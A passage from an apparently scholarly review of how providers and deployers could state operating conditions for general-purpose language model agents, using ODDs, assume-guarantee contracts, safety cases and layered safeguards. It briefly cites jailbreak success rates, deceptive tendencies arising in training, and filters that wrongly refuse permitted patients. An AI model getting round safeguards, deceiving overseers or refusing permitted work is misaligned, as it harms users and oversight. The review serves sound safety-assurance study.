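Some firms now run platforms for agents instead of building agents one at a time. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its Eliza platform, and the payments company Stripe has a platform that connects one agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools. Hsu and colleagues describe the ODD of such a platform as "open by construction", because the available tools vary from session to session and staff constantly create and change agents. They say a single Profile for the whole platform would be "too broad to bind anything". The problem is greater for a general-purpose model, since its provider chooses neither the tools nor the users.

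Their remedy is a Platform Baseline Profile, which sets upper limits for every session instead of describing a use. No agent may exceed a stated autonomy tier without passing a stated check. Software must make actions outside a stated set unavailable, not just a written rule forbid them. No session may reach data outside its authorised context. The platform must also have a closed register of tools and a permanent record of what each session could do.

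Each agent on the platform then has an ordinary Profile that inherits these limits. An assessor can verify the platform once for thousands of agents, but one breach of the ceiling voids the baseline and every Profile that depends on it. The baseline covers only containment. It could show that the hospital's assistant cannot reach another patient's records, but not that the assistant books the right appointment.

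The draft's examples are platforms that firms run for their own staff. If the hospital rented its platform from a software company, that company would have to supply the baseline, and the deployer would no longer state all the conditions.

### Two related proposals

Tuan and Sanyal's Agent Operational Envelope, from June 2026, also has five parts: permitted actions, subject domains, safety properties that must always hold, regulatory rules and an autonomy level. A Trust Certificate ties the envelope to test results for one version of the agent, and the certificate becomes invalid if the code, the model or the underlying description of the industry changes. An agent that passes at least 95% of its test scenarios is approved, one that passes 80% to 95% needs a person's permission, and anything lower is blocked. Under that rule, an agent could be approved despite failing a few dangerous scenarios.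 The Profile's floors would prevent such an approval.

Their pilot tested a way of generating scenarios, not the certificate. Scenarios based on a structured description of an industry and its rules covered 48.3% of 125 regulatory requirements, against 33.1% for scenarios built around invented users. The first method's advantage over plain prompting was not statistically significant. The certificate would require 95% coverage, about twice what the best method achieved, and no agent in the pilot reached the pass rate for approval. Tuan founded the company that develops the platform in the study.

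*AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) starts earlier, with the question of whether a deployment is worthwhile. The deployer sets out its aims and legal obligations, identifies the risks, works out which tests, controls and records it needs, and checks whether it has them. It then writes an Agent Operating Envelope, which sets out permitted and prohibited actions, approvals and limits. An independence level from 0 to 4 summarises the envelope.

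In their fictional example, a bank wants an assistant that explains bills and helps customers pay them. The bank lacks most of the necessary tests and controls, so it authorises engineering work but not deployment. If the bank later fills these gaps, the assistant could operate at level 2, preparing payments for the customer to approve one by one. Changing the model would trigger a targeted reassessment. Cuneo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the method empirically.

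### Regulating uses instead of models

Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, similarly argues that governments should regulate what people do with AI, not how companies build it. He compares a model to a hammer. The law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer, but has no separate regime for how hammers are made. Lawmakers likewise did not regulate the internet's basic protocols and held the people who built on them responsible.

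Perault argues that most of the harmful conduct in question is already illegal, so governments should focus on enforcing existing law. He says rules on model development would burden startups, which cannot assign dozens of lawyers to compliance, and would not directly protect consumers. His employer invests in such startups and would gain from lighter rules on them.

Perault asks less of the deployer than Hsu and colleagues do. He would hold the hospital responsible for breaking the law, but he doesn't propose that it state operating conditions beforehand. The hammer comparison also suits deliberate misuse better than a malfunction, such as a wrong answer to a patient's question about a blood thinner.

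In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) object that some dangerous properties, such as a tendency to deceive, arise during training, and that users can rarely detect them or deal with them competently. They would regulate the large companies that develop the most advanced systems. They are concerned with the new risks of those systems, so the objection doesn't show that a provider should write the conditions for an appointment assistant. They also accept that safety is often more a property of the systems and processes around a model than of the model itself.

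In June 2026, a White House executive order, a bipartisan draft bill in Congress and a rewritten state bill all aimed to regulate the use of AI and leave its development to the builders, according to AI Central's *Free to Build*. But by September, Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) also found lawmakers more willing to regulate development, though not necessarily soon.

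### Updates, costs and self-assessment

A deployer's claim can lapse without the deployer doing anything, because the provider can replace the model that the deployer tested. Hsu and colleagues describe a bank whose supplier releases a new model version, and the bank suspends the agent's Profile until it has retested. That works only if the bank learns of the change. A hospital that missed an update would go on relying on a void Profile. Hsu and colleagues propose monitoring agents and keeping validity periods short, and they suggest that Profiles could lapse automatically unless the deployer renews them. They accept that some risk remains between checks and leave open which changes require a full set of new tests.

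Retesting is a heavy burden for a small organisation. Showing that the assistant leaves its scope in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations would again take about 3,000 trials without a failure. At two minutes per trial, checking them would take a member of staff 100 hours, and doing this every month would take more than half of a full-time job.

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a similar worry about legislation. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have made companies write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect people's access to jobs or services. They think the bill could have applied to an employer who used a language model to help draft a job description. Deployers would also have had to answer technical questions that expert researchers might struggle with.

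Hsu and colleagues reply that low-risk agents don't need the most expensive evidence. Level 1 Profiles should be cheap enough to cover every agent an institution runs, and an agent on a verified platform inherits the platform's checks. They also hope that shared benchmarks will help banks that cannot afford their own tests. MLCommons' *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026), a letter to the international Financial Stability Board, concedes that no single agency, provider or deployer can efficiently bear the cost of realistic tests on its own. MLCommons proposes neutral bodies like itself as the solution, so it has a stake in that conclusion.

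Even with benchmarks, the hospital would still need to test the assistant locally. Benchmarks test agents in a shared reference environment so that institutions can compare results. Under the draft's rules, they add no assurance about how an agent behaves in production, so the hospital would not know how the assistant handles its own patients.

A Level 1 Profile is easy to produce because it records only what the hospital believes it has deployed, so it proves little. Hsu and colleagues answer that the Profile is labelled "self-reported" and that compiling one can expose contradictions, such as a policy of read-only access alongside a credential that allows changes. Level 2 tests would catch many false claims, but the institution runs those tests too, and Hsu and colleagues admit that institutions have an incentive to classify their agents favourably. Level 3 would deal with this better,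 but nobody has yet settled who qualifies as an independent assessor or which conflict-of-interest rules apply.

The Profile is still a proposal, and the draft reports no trial of it. The plan has five phases, the first of which would check whether two institutions describe the same deployment in the same words. In the second, institutions would write Level 1 Profiles for real agents and measure the effort. The work could stop there if the Profiles take too much effort or don't help anyone make decisions.

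## The view that provider and deployer must each state part

The hazard estimate for the blood-thinner question needed figures from both the provider and the hospital. If the duty were divided, each would state what it knows in a form that lets the other check whether the two statements are compatible.

### Upstream and downstream safety

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) offers terms for this division. Downstream safety is the traditional work of safety engineers, who assess a product in the setting where people will use it. A humanoid robot in a care home works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its makers would limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the same robot mainly endangers maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to disable its autonomy before they start work. Upstream safety concerns a general-purpose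 model before anyone has chosen its setting. Developers evaluate what the model can do, ask experts to attack it, and add safeguards, mostly against dangers such as help with bioweapons or cyberattacks.

Upstream test results are hard to interpret without knowing how the model will be used. McDermid and colleagues note that jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, succeed tens of percent of the time in some evaluations. Safety engineers may aim for one unsafe failure in a million hours of operation. Whether that jailbreak success rate is acceptable depends on what the model is connected to.

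Somebody therefore still has to analyse the particular application, as *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) also concludes. But the hospital can't do that well without knowing how the model tends to fail, and upstream work could help it find out.

McDermid and colleagues suggest that the provider could pass this knowledge on as general classes of deviation, drawn from its tests, for the deployer to interpret. These would serve like the prompts in a hazard and operability study, such as "omission", "commission" and "other than", which engineers use to ask what would happen if the system deviated from its purpose in that way. For example, if the provider reported that its model sometimes carries out an action that the user has only asked about, the hospital would ask whether the assistant could cancel an operation when a patient only wants to know how to cancel.

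The paper calls this proposal speculative. Engineers can say what counts as a deviation in a conventional system because its purpose is narrow. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so the hospital would have to supply one.

### One safety case for both

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, propose a safety case that could hold both halves. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The case has up to four linked parts, which the hospital's assistant could fill as follows:

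- The ethics argument asks whether the benefits and risks fall fairly on everyone affected. The hospital would have to consider patients who write in Tigrinya and always get sent to the telephone.
- The system argument covers the hazards of the whole deployment and the controls on them, including the calendar permissions, the filter for medical questions and the telephone desk.
- The purpose-specific model argument covers whatever adapts the model to its task. If the assistant consults the hospital's own leaflets, the justification for that belongs here.
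- The general-purpose model argument covers the model's capabilities and built-in safeguards, with the provider's evaluations as evidence.

The system argument has to show that the system is sufficiently safe both inside and outside its defined operating context. If the hospital declared nights out of scope, it would still have to show what happens to a patient who writes at 3 a.m.

Habli and colleagues emphasize traceability most, meaning an unbroken chain of reasoning from a possible harm to the model's training and tests. They illustrate it with an experimental system that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden change of dose can cause serious harm. The original model recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. The researchers added a penalty for such changes, adjusted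 the model's inputs and retrained it, reducing the figure to 8%.

They could do this because they controlled both the training and the clinical analysis. A hospital that rents a model can trace a hazard to the model's behaviour, but it then has to either ask the provider to change the model or put its own control around it.

Habli and colleagues say that safety arguments for general-purpose models are at an early stage and that the field urgently needs case studies of real systems. They also acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that requiring safety cases works in general, and that a review after the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft highlighted the risk that they become a paper exercise.

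### Safety elements out of context

Car makers and their suppliers already divide safety work in a similar way. According to Electronic Specifier's *Components taken out of context*, component makers often did not know how a vehicle would use their parts or which other parts would surround them. ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of vehicle electronics, therefore introduced the "safety element out of context", a safety-related component that its maker develops without a particular vehicle in mind.

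The component maker imagines a plausible use and writes down its assumptions. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) describes two kinds. Assumptions of use concern the finished system, such as its timing and the safety mechanisms elsewhere in the vehicle. Assumptions of environment include interfaces, electrical characteristics and physical limits. The maker tests the component under these assumptions and writes a safety manual for the car maker on how to integrate, configure and test it.

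The car maker, as integrator, then has to show that the assumptions hold. Microchip's safety document *Abbreviations and Definitions* requires the integrator to verify and fulfil all assumptions of use. According to Renesas, another chip maker, an assumption that does not fit the new vehicle triggers an impact analysis.

A provider could write a similar manual for its model. These entries are illustrative:

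| Provider's assumption | How the hospital could show that it holds | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Messages are in English or Spanish | Software detects the language before the model replies | A patient switches language halfway through a message |
| Messages have at most 1,000 words | The web form rejects longer ones | A patient splits a discharge letter into five messages |
| Users are adults | The patient's login gives a date of birth | A child uses a parent's login |
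| Other software checks who may change a booking | The calendar accepts changes only to the logged-in patient's bookings | Staff later grant the assistant wider access |
| The model version is the one tested | The contract fixes the version or requires notice of a change | The provider retires the old version |

The precedent also shows how difficult this can be. McDermid and colleagues report that one of them advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A car might have a motor at each wheel, one on the rear axle with another at each front wheel, or motors at the rear only. Analysing all the possible arrangements was more complex than analysing one actual design. A language model has many more possible arrangements than a motor, because its customers can keep devising new ones.

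*Safety Element out of Context* (2012) identified dividing safety work along the supply chain as a challenge soon after the standard appeared. Electronic Specifier reports that many component makers were highly critical at first but most have since learned to produce the documentation. This is encouraging, at least about their ability to document their work.

### The assume-guarantee form

Computer scientists have a precise way to write such a division, called an assume-guarantee contract. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) defines it as a pair $(A, G)$, where A states assumptions about a component's inputs and G states what the component will deliver if they hold. The component satisfies the contract if

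$$A \Rightarrow G,$$

meaning that whenever A is true, G is true as well. The surroundings are valid if they satisfy A. For the hospital, A could be the table's assumptions and G could be that the assistant changes only the booking the patient named. The provider shows that A leads to G, the hospital shows that A holds, and G follows.

"If A, then G" is also true whenever A is false, whatever the component does. If A excludes messages in Tigrinya, and a patient writes in Tigrinya and the assistant cancels the wrong appointment, the provider has still kept its promise. The contract protects the patient only if the hospital ensures that A holds.

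It therefore matters a good deal whether the parties write a condition into the assumptions (A) or the guarantees (G). *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. The contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation, and the agent guarantees that it will stay within the authorised limit. A customer's refund request is a trigger inside the guarantee, not an assumption, and creates an obligation for the agent.

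Either A or G could cover the blood-thinner question. If A includes "patients will not ask about medicines", the hospital has to keep such questions away from the model. If G includes "the model declines whenever a patient asks about medicines", the provider has to make it do so. Many disputes about who must state the conditions could become disputes about whether a particular line belongs in A or G, which are easier to settle.

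No provider can promise that a language model will always satisfy G, so providers have to promise a probability that it will. *ScenicProver* (2025) defines the probability of satisfying a contract over a distribution of runs of the system. The same model can therefore have one probability of satisfying G in the provider's tests, another at the hospital and a third at a bank.

### Three layers of guarantees

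In their May 2026 position paper, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues apply such contracts to AI agents. They argue that a single safeguard can't be enough because the facts it needs become available at different times. They propose three layers, each guaranteeing what the next assumes. Agents on a bank's platform inherit the platform's limits in a similar way.

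In their example, a caregiver tells a service robot to visit three rooms, bring water if needed and leave residents alone during rest periods. The first layer checks the plan against the caregiver's authority and the rules and would reject a visit during a rest period. The second checks whether current conditions lie within the operational design domain (ODD) and blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way there. The third controls the robot's movements and stops it when a resident steps into the corridor. In the hospital example, which involves no physical movement, the third layer could be the calendar software's check on each change.

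The probability that all three layers hold is the probability that the first holds, times the probability that the second holds given the first, times the probability that the third holds given the first two. With the paper's illustrative figures,

$$0.95 \times 0.94 \times 0.96 = 0.857.$$

Engineers who know only how often each layer holds overall (0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 in the paper) can still calculate a guaranteed minimum for how often all three hold together, which is 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77. Improving the other layers may not make up for a weak one. If the second layer's rate falls to 0.75, the minimum drops to 0.62, and raising both of the others to 0.99 brings it back only to 0.73.

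Operating outside the ODD invalidates every guarantee further down the chain. The calculation also treats the model as fixed, so each new version requires estimating all the probabilities again from new runs. They are hard to estimate even for one version, because standard statistical bounds assume independent trials and each step of a run depends on the steps before it. If several layers use the same model, a single fault can also break them together. Bensalem and colleagues therefore present the probabilities as a target for certification, not as certificates usable today.

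The paper does not assign the layers to organisations. All three are outside the model, so the deployer would probably do most of the work. The provider would contribute mainly by keeping the model stable or giving notice when it changes.

### How much failure comes from outside the scope

A small calculation shows why the hospital needs figures from both parties. All the numbers are invented. Suppose that a share $q$ = 2% of conversations fall outside the provider's stated assumptions. The assistant fails, by giving a wrong answer or taking a wrong action, in $f_{in}$ = 0.5% of conversations in scope and $f_{out}$ = 20% of those out of scope. The overall failure rate is

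$$(1-q)f_{in} + q f_{out} = 0.98 \times 0.005 + 0.02 \times 0.20 = 0.0089,$$

or 0.89%. The 2% of conversations that are out of scope cause about 45% of the failures. With 5,000 conversations a month, the assistant would fail about 45 times, and 20 of those failures would come from just 100 conversations.

The provider's contract would look better than this, because *ScenicProver* counts a run that breaks the assumptions as satisfying the contract. Only failures that occur while the assumptions hold count against it, so the model would satisfy its contract in 99.51% of conversations.

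Now suppose the hospital adds a filter that stops 80% of out-of-scope conversations and wrongly refuses 3% of the rest. The failure rate becomes

$$0.98 \times 0.97 \times 0.005 + 0.02 \times 0.20 \times 0.20 \approx 0.0056,$$

or about 0.56% of all conversations. The cost is that the hospital wrongly refuses 0.98 × 0.03, or about 2.9%, of them. In a month it would avoid about 17 failures and turn away 147 patients whom the assistant was allowed to help, nearly nine for each failure avoided. That is a good bargain if the failures are strokes and the telephone desk is open. It is a poor one if they are mostly wrong directions to the car park.

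The parties differ in which of these numbers they could find out:

| Number | Invented value | Who could know it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in scope | 0.5% | The provider, from its tests, with a check by the hospital on its own conversations |
| Failure rate out of scope | 20% | Neither party well: the provider can test some examples, and the hospital sees the real ones only in use |
| Share of conversations out of scope | 2% | The hospital, from a pilot or its telephone records |
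| Out-of-scope conversations the filter stops | 80% | Whoever builds the filter, using the hospital's messages |
| In-scope conversations the filter refuses | 3% | The hospital, by reviewing refusals |

The share of out-of-scope conversations can change without the provider doing anything. If it doubled to 4%, perhaps because the hospital advertised the assistant to a new community, the failure rate without the filter would rise from 0.89% to 1.28%, but the provider's test results would stay the same.

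The calculation also assumes that the assistant does no worse on the messages that get past the filter than on other out-of-scope messages. That may be optimistic. McDermid and colleagues warn that two models trained on the same data will probably share limitations, so a filter built on a similar model could miss the messages that the assistant handles worst. If the assistant failed on 40% instead of 20% of the messages that got through, the overall rate with the filter would be about 0.64%.

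### Partnership on AI's voluntary division

Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose guidance draws on industry, academia and civil society, published the most detailed voluntary division of these tasks in *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024). It includes a checklist for advanced models that customers reach through the provider's servers, as the hospital does. Under the checklist, the provider should disclose intended uses, foreseeable unintended uses, and its test results with their gaps. It should also give the companies that build on the model clear documentation of appropriate uses and limitations, publish terms of use, and monitor the model after release. Those companies still have a crucial role in anticipating the risks of their own deployments.

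A second checklist covers models that anyone can download. For each measure, Partnership on AI names the party with the main responsibility, and often another that should support it. The provider is mainly responsible for documentation, while the companies that adapt the model or build applications with it are mainly responsible for filters, tests and monitoring for a particular use. Partnership on AI acknowledges that smaller organisations may struggle with the cost, and that providers of open models can do little to ensure that anyone follows their guidance. Providers of closed models have more direct ways to monitor and moderate use, as Partnership on AI (2024) noted in separate work on open models.

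This is close to the division between a component maker and an integrator, except that the second checklist doesn't require application developers to show that their use lies within the conditions the provider tested. They are expected to have safeguards suited to their use, but a hospital could install a sensible filter and never compare its patients' messages with the provider's documentation.

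The guidance is also voluntary, unlike the statutes that divide the duty, and uptake is uneven. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed 13 organisations and found that several leaders are working out what information to share and how, while the rest often lag. The public still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Without that information, the hospital can't learn much from other deployers about how the model fails when used out of scope.

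### Assumptions that nobody checks

When the duty is divided, a risk can go unhandled because each party expects the other to handle it. Suppose the provider writes its manual on the assumption that customers will screen out medical questions, while a hospital assumes that the model will decline them. If a patient asks about a blood thinner and the model answers wrongly, each party can blame the other.

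*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a worked safety case for a company called RobotCorp, which uses Google's Gemini 2.5 to write and submit software changes. RobotCorp vouches for the model as it has configured it, but lists the base model, as supplied, among the things it relies on without vouching for them. A customer can reasonably stop there, provided someone else has vouched for the base model under assumptions that match RobotCorp's use.

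Providers don't always state those assumptions, and an integrator can't verify the ones left unstated. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one framework for acknowledging that safety cases require many assumptions but not saying what they are.

Defenders of a divided duty can answer that the car industry faced the same problem and made the integrator responsible for every stated assumption. The hospital and the provider could go through the list of assumptions before launch and record who must check each one. Traceability would then help an investigator find out who had failed to do so. This process would not help with assumptions that neither party thought of.

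Software can enforce some assumptions, so nobody has to rely on a manual. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) considers a language model that turns text into structured input for another program. The program's guarantee holds only if the program tolerates any output from the model or a validation step enforces the program's assumptions. For example, the calendar's block on other patients' bookings holds whatever the model outputs.

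Permission settings can't block advice on medicines, so the hospital would need some other check for it. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (2025) proposes comparing live inputs with the data used to train and test a model, on the grounds that those data encode its assumptions. This could catch a message in Tigrinya, but the provider holds the data, so it would have to run the comparison or supply a tool for it. The blood-thinner question is out of scope only because the hospital excluded it. It is an ordinary question for a model trained on a large part of the internet, so the comparison would probably let it through.

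Bensalem and colleagues suggest using "robust contracts", in which a small breach of an assumption would weaken the guarantee by at most a proportionate amount instead of voiding it. A message of 1,050 words, where the limit is 1,000, would then reduce the hospital's protection only slightly. This requires measuring how far an input lies outside the assumptions, which is easy for length. They accept that nobody yet has a suitable measure for meaning, so no one could calculate how far a question about moving an operation is from one about stopping a drug before it.

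A provider might also exploit the form by writing very narrow assumptions. If its manual assumed that a qualified person would check every reply, almost any failure would be the hospital's fault, and the model would have a nearly perfect record under the contract. The hospital can best protect itself by measuring, before it buys, what share of its real conversations would satisfy the assumptions. The provider's promise is worth having if that share is 98%, but at 30% the hospital would have to assess most of its use alone.

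Small deployers may lack the skill or bargaining power to state their part of the conditions, which is a reason to involve others. McDermid and colleagues suggest that developers or deployers present a safety case while a separate team presents a "risk case" against it. Sector regulators would judge uses in their own fields and draw on a national AI regulator for knowledge of the models. Before any patient asks about blood thinners, a health regulator could then ask both the provider and the hospital who is responsible for stopping that question.

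## The view that no useful boundary can be written for a general-purpose model

Sceptics see the lack of a measure for meaning as part of a larger problem. They doubt that anyone, provider or deployer, can write a useful boundary for a general-purpose model. They make three separate arguments: text has no scale on which to mark a boundary, any boundary would be too narrow for a capable model, and a boundary mainly protects whoever wrote it.

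### Text has no natural axes

The limits of the motorway feature were mostly numbers. Speed, rainfall and time of day can each be measured on a scale, so the feature's maker can write "95 km/h" and anyone can tell whether a car is within the limit. A scale also helps with testing, because if the car brakes well at 80 km/h and at 95, an engineer has physical grounds for expecting it to brake well at 88.

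A language model receives a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines the space of inputs as all the finite strings that a vocabulary allows, and notes that this sets language models apart from models that work on continuous data. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ strings of ten tokens. The main obstacle to writing a boundary, though, is that no sentence lies between two others in the way that 88 km/h lies between 80 and 95. A range of speeds can be specified by its two ends even though it contains infinitely many values. "I take a blood thinner, can I move my operation?" and "I'm moving my operation, can I stop my blood thinner?" share most of their words, but the hospital wants its assistant to answer only the first.

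*Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, a 2024 report from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, makes this argument most clearly. The institute's researchers favour extending the operational design domain (ODD) from cars to AI applications in general, but they call an equivalent for foundation models "practically impossible" to construct because it would require a systematic description of every possible input. Developers therefore compare models on benchmarks instead of running targeted tests.

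Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, describe general-purpose AI as a technology with "no defined operational scope", and they find a similar problem in its outputs. A face-matching system is either right or wrong about whether two pictures show the same person, but a summary of a witness statement can mislead by omission even when every sentence in it is true. A police force that stated the operating conditions would still lack an agreed standard for good performance within them. The hospital can judge its assistant's performance more easily, because its calendar shows whether the assistant moved the right appointment.

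One possible reply is that an engineer could draw a boundary using the numbers in a model's embeddings as axes. An embedding is a list of typically 512 or more numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. However, the individual numbers don't measure anything as plain as rainfall, so the hospital couldn't explain the limit to a patient or a regulator. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) also warn that inputs with different meanings can end up close together inside a neural network.

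The Fraunhofer argument applies to the model as supplied, before anyone has chosen a use for it. The same report tells application developers to define which inputs they permit. Its example is an assistant for internet faults that receives a cake recipe, which is obviously outside its domain. The argument therefore counts against a provider trying to bound everything its model might do, but the hospital can still write a boundary for appointments.

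### A list of conditions may be too narrow and soon out of date

The case against narrow lists is a reconstruction from points that people make for other purposes. The Fraunhofer report points out that an AI application is valuable because it generalises, meaning that it works on inputs that were not in its training data. Limiting use to what somebody has tested gives up some of that value. The hospital's assistant may be excellent in Portuguese, but if its stated scope is English and Spanish, a Portuguese speaker has to wait for the telephone desk.

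Such a list could also become outdated quickly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that the company's rules for its models used to include an instruction to show their work before answering a problem that required calculation, but that newer models learn to do this in training. A limit of ten exchanges, written for one version of a model, might become just as unnecessary.

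This is a good argument that limits have drawbacks, as the hospital found when its filter turned away 147 patients a month. It is a less convincing argument against having limits, because the hospital can't know in advance which ones are unnecessary. Somebody has to test the assistant in Portuguese to learn that it is excellent, and the hospital can then add the language to the list. An expiry date, like the one on an Agent Reliability Profile, deals with much of the problem of limits going out of date.

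OpenAI doesn't draw the sceptics' conclusion either. It argues that ambiguity becomes more harmful as models grow more capable and more widely used. It also accepts that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. The strength of the sceptics' argument therefore depends on how often models fail when conditions change.

### A boundary may shift blame

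The suspicion that a boundary mainly serves to shift blame is also a reconstruction, which extends the worry about narrow assumptions in a contract to any written scope. A provider can write "not for medical advice" with almost no effort and then blame the hospital for bad advice about a blood thinner. The hospital can then shift the blame to its patients with a similar notice on its website.

Relins and Birks argue that developers of a narrow AI tool do much of the safety work in the course of building it, because they have to specify its task, inspect the training data and measure errors. A police force that writes a prompt for a general-purpose model can skip these steps, which makes safety an optional addition. They also warn that tailored packaging can make such a tool look purpose-built, even though the model inside it is still general-purpose. A written scope could give the same false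 impression.

Even car makers and their suppliers don't always connect the written boundary to the engineering. *Setting AI in context* (2022), an interview study of an automotive supplier's problems, found that people left assumptions about operating conditions undocumented and that the developers of individual functions were too little involved in defining those conditions.

However, stating the limits of Autosteer did not free Tesla from liability, since the Miami jury still found it partly at fault for the Key Largo crash. A boundary shifts blame most easily when whoever sets it doesn't have to enforce it. A company that makes cars with Level 3 or higher automation has to build them to detect the conditions it excludes and provide a fallback. A model provider that likewise had to detect and refuse medical questions would gain much less by declaring them out of scope.

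### Trusting the model's behaviour instead

Some sceptics conclude that general-purpose models should not be used for serious work. Relins and Birks recommend that police forces pause operational use until adequate evidence exists. *Assured autonomy* (2025) quotes Cummings's stronger view that generative AI is "too dangerous to include in safety-critical systems". The alternative that suits providers better is to base trust on how the model behaves everywhere, including whether it detects its own limits.

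The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, comes closest to this. It ranks instructions by authority. Neither developers nor users can override the hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb. Defaults apply when nobody has asked for anything different. Some, such as tone, can change with the context, while others, such as truthfulness, change only if there is an explicit instruction.

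A deployer can restrict what the model does within the hard rules. The hospital could instruct the assistant to discuss only appointments and to refer medical questions to a nurse. A model that followed the Spec would then decline to answer the question about blood thinners, even if the patient insisted.

OpenAI expects trust in a model to depend increasingly on its dispositions, such as communicating uncertainty well, respecting the limits of its authority and avoiding bad surprises. When an action has side effects, the model should consider whether the action is reversible and proportionate to its purpose. An assistant with these dispositions would check before cancelling a patient's operation, even if nobody had listed cancellation as a hazard. The approach's main attraction is that it could protect patients in situations that no list covers.

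However, the hospital's instruction to discuss only appointments is itself a boundary. The hospital wrote it in ordinary language and left the model to interpret it, so someone still has to find out how well the model does that. OpenAI also says that its assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or intent, or what safeguards exist outside the model.

The Spec is also a target for behaviour, which OpenAI usually aims to describe up to three months ahead. The company says that no training process can cover every situation. It has released a small set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Spec's assertions as possible. These are useful for finding rules that a model breaks, but the hospital can't use them to work out how often the assistant will break those rules with its patients.

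Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, observe that attention tends to shift from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI" as systems contain more AI components, and argue that the opposite is required. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, accept that general-purpose components can exceed the context-specific bounds of established assurance methods, but they still build on the BIG Argument, which keeps the safety case tied to a particular setting.

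### Deriving a boundary from data

Engineers have recently tried to compute boundaries instead of writing them by hand, which gives the argument about measurement a practical test. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, a January 2026 paper from the German Aerospace Center that its authors later revised, derives an ODD from recorded conditions. Suppose the hospital described each past conversation by two numbers, its length in words and its number of exchanges. Each conversation would then be a point on a graph, and the method would work as follows:

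1. The engineers separate records that belong in the ODD from records that do not. They set some of the valid ones aside for step 5 and remove duplicates from the rest.
2. They place a smooth bump, called a kernel, on each remaining valid record. Its height is 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance. Records with close neighbours get wide bumps and isolated ones get narrow bumps, so a single odd conversation adds little to the ODD.
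3. They combine the heights of all the bumps at a point $x$ into one score, the affinity:

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr).$$

If two bumps have heights of 0.6 and 0.5 at that point and the others are close to 0, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

4. They check the score at every record known to be invalid. If it is too high, they shrink the bump that contributes most and check again.
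5. They use the valid records from step 1 to choose a cut-off. With an error budget of 10%, a new valid condition should have at most a 10% chance of scoring below it. Any condition that reaches the cut-off counts as inside the ODD.

The researchers tested the method on artificial problems with two to twelve dimensions and on data from two aircraft collision-avoidance systems. On the aircraft data, more than 99% of the test points it accepted were inside the known ODD. But with the 10% budget it accepted only 59% of the valid points for one system and 46% for the other, because the recorded data did not cover large parts of the ODD. In a sparse five-dimensional problem, the derived region overlapped the true one by less than 3% under one setting of the bump width and by up to 59% under another.

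The method can therefore produce a measurable boundary from numerical data, though possibly a very cautious one. The bigger problem for the hospital is that the method finds where data are dense, which may not be where operation is safe. If patients often ask about blood thinners, the method will put those conversations inside the ODD unless somebody has labelled them as invalid. The hospital would also need embeddings to represent what patients mean, and these typically have at least 512 dimensions, far more than the twelve the researchers tested.

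### Checking coverage in many dimensions

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants test data to cover the whole ODD, but has not settled how an applicant should demonstrate this. In April 2026, Stefani and colleagues, also at the German Aerospace Center, proposed a procedure in which engineers group related conditions, work out how they depend on one another, remove impossible or harmless combinations, divide what remains into bins, and check whether the tests reach every combination of bins.

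They tried it on VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft by changing height. Five variables describe an encounter: the difference in height, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the previous advice. With the researchers' choice of bins, the number of combinations is

$$100 \times 32 \times 32 \times 60 \times 9 = 55{,}296{,}000.$$

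They skipped the grouping step because there were so few variables. They reduced the total to 192,000 combinations by holding the other aircraft's vertical speed fixed and leaving out the previous advice. They then removed combinations in which the aircraft were moving apart or could not close the vertical gap in time, which left 76,416. For example, at 3,200 feet per minute, the greatest vertical closing speed in these scenarios, the gap can shrink by about 533 feet in 10 seconds, so an aircraft 1,000 feet above with 10 seconds to go poses no danger.

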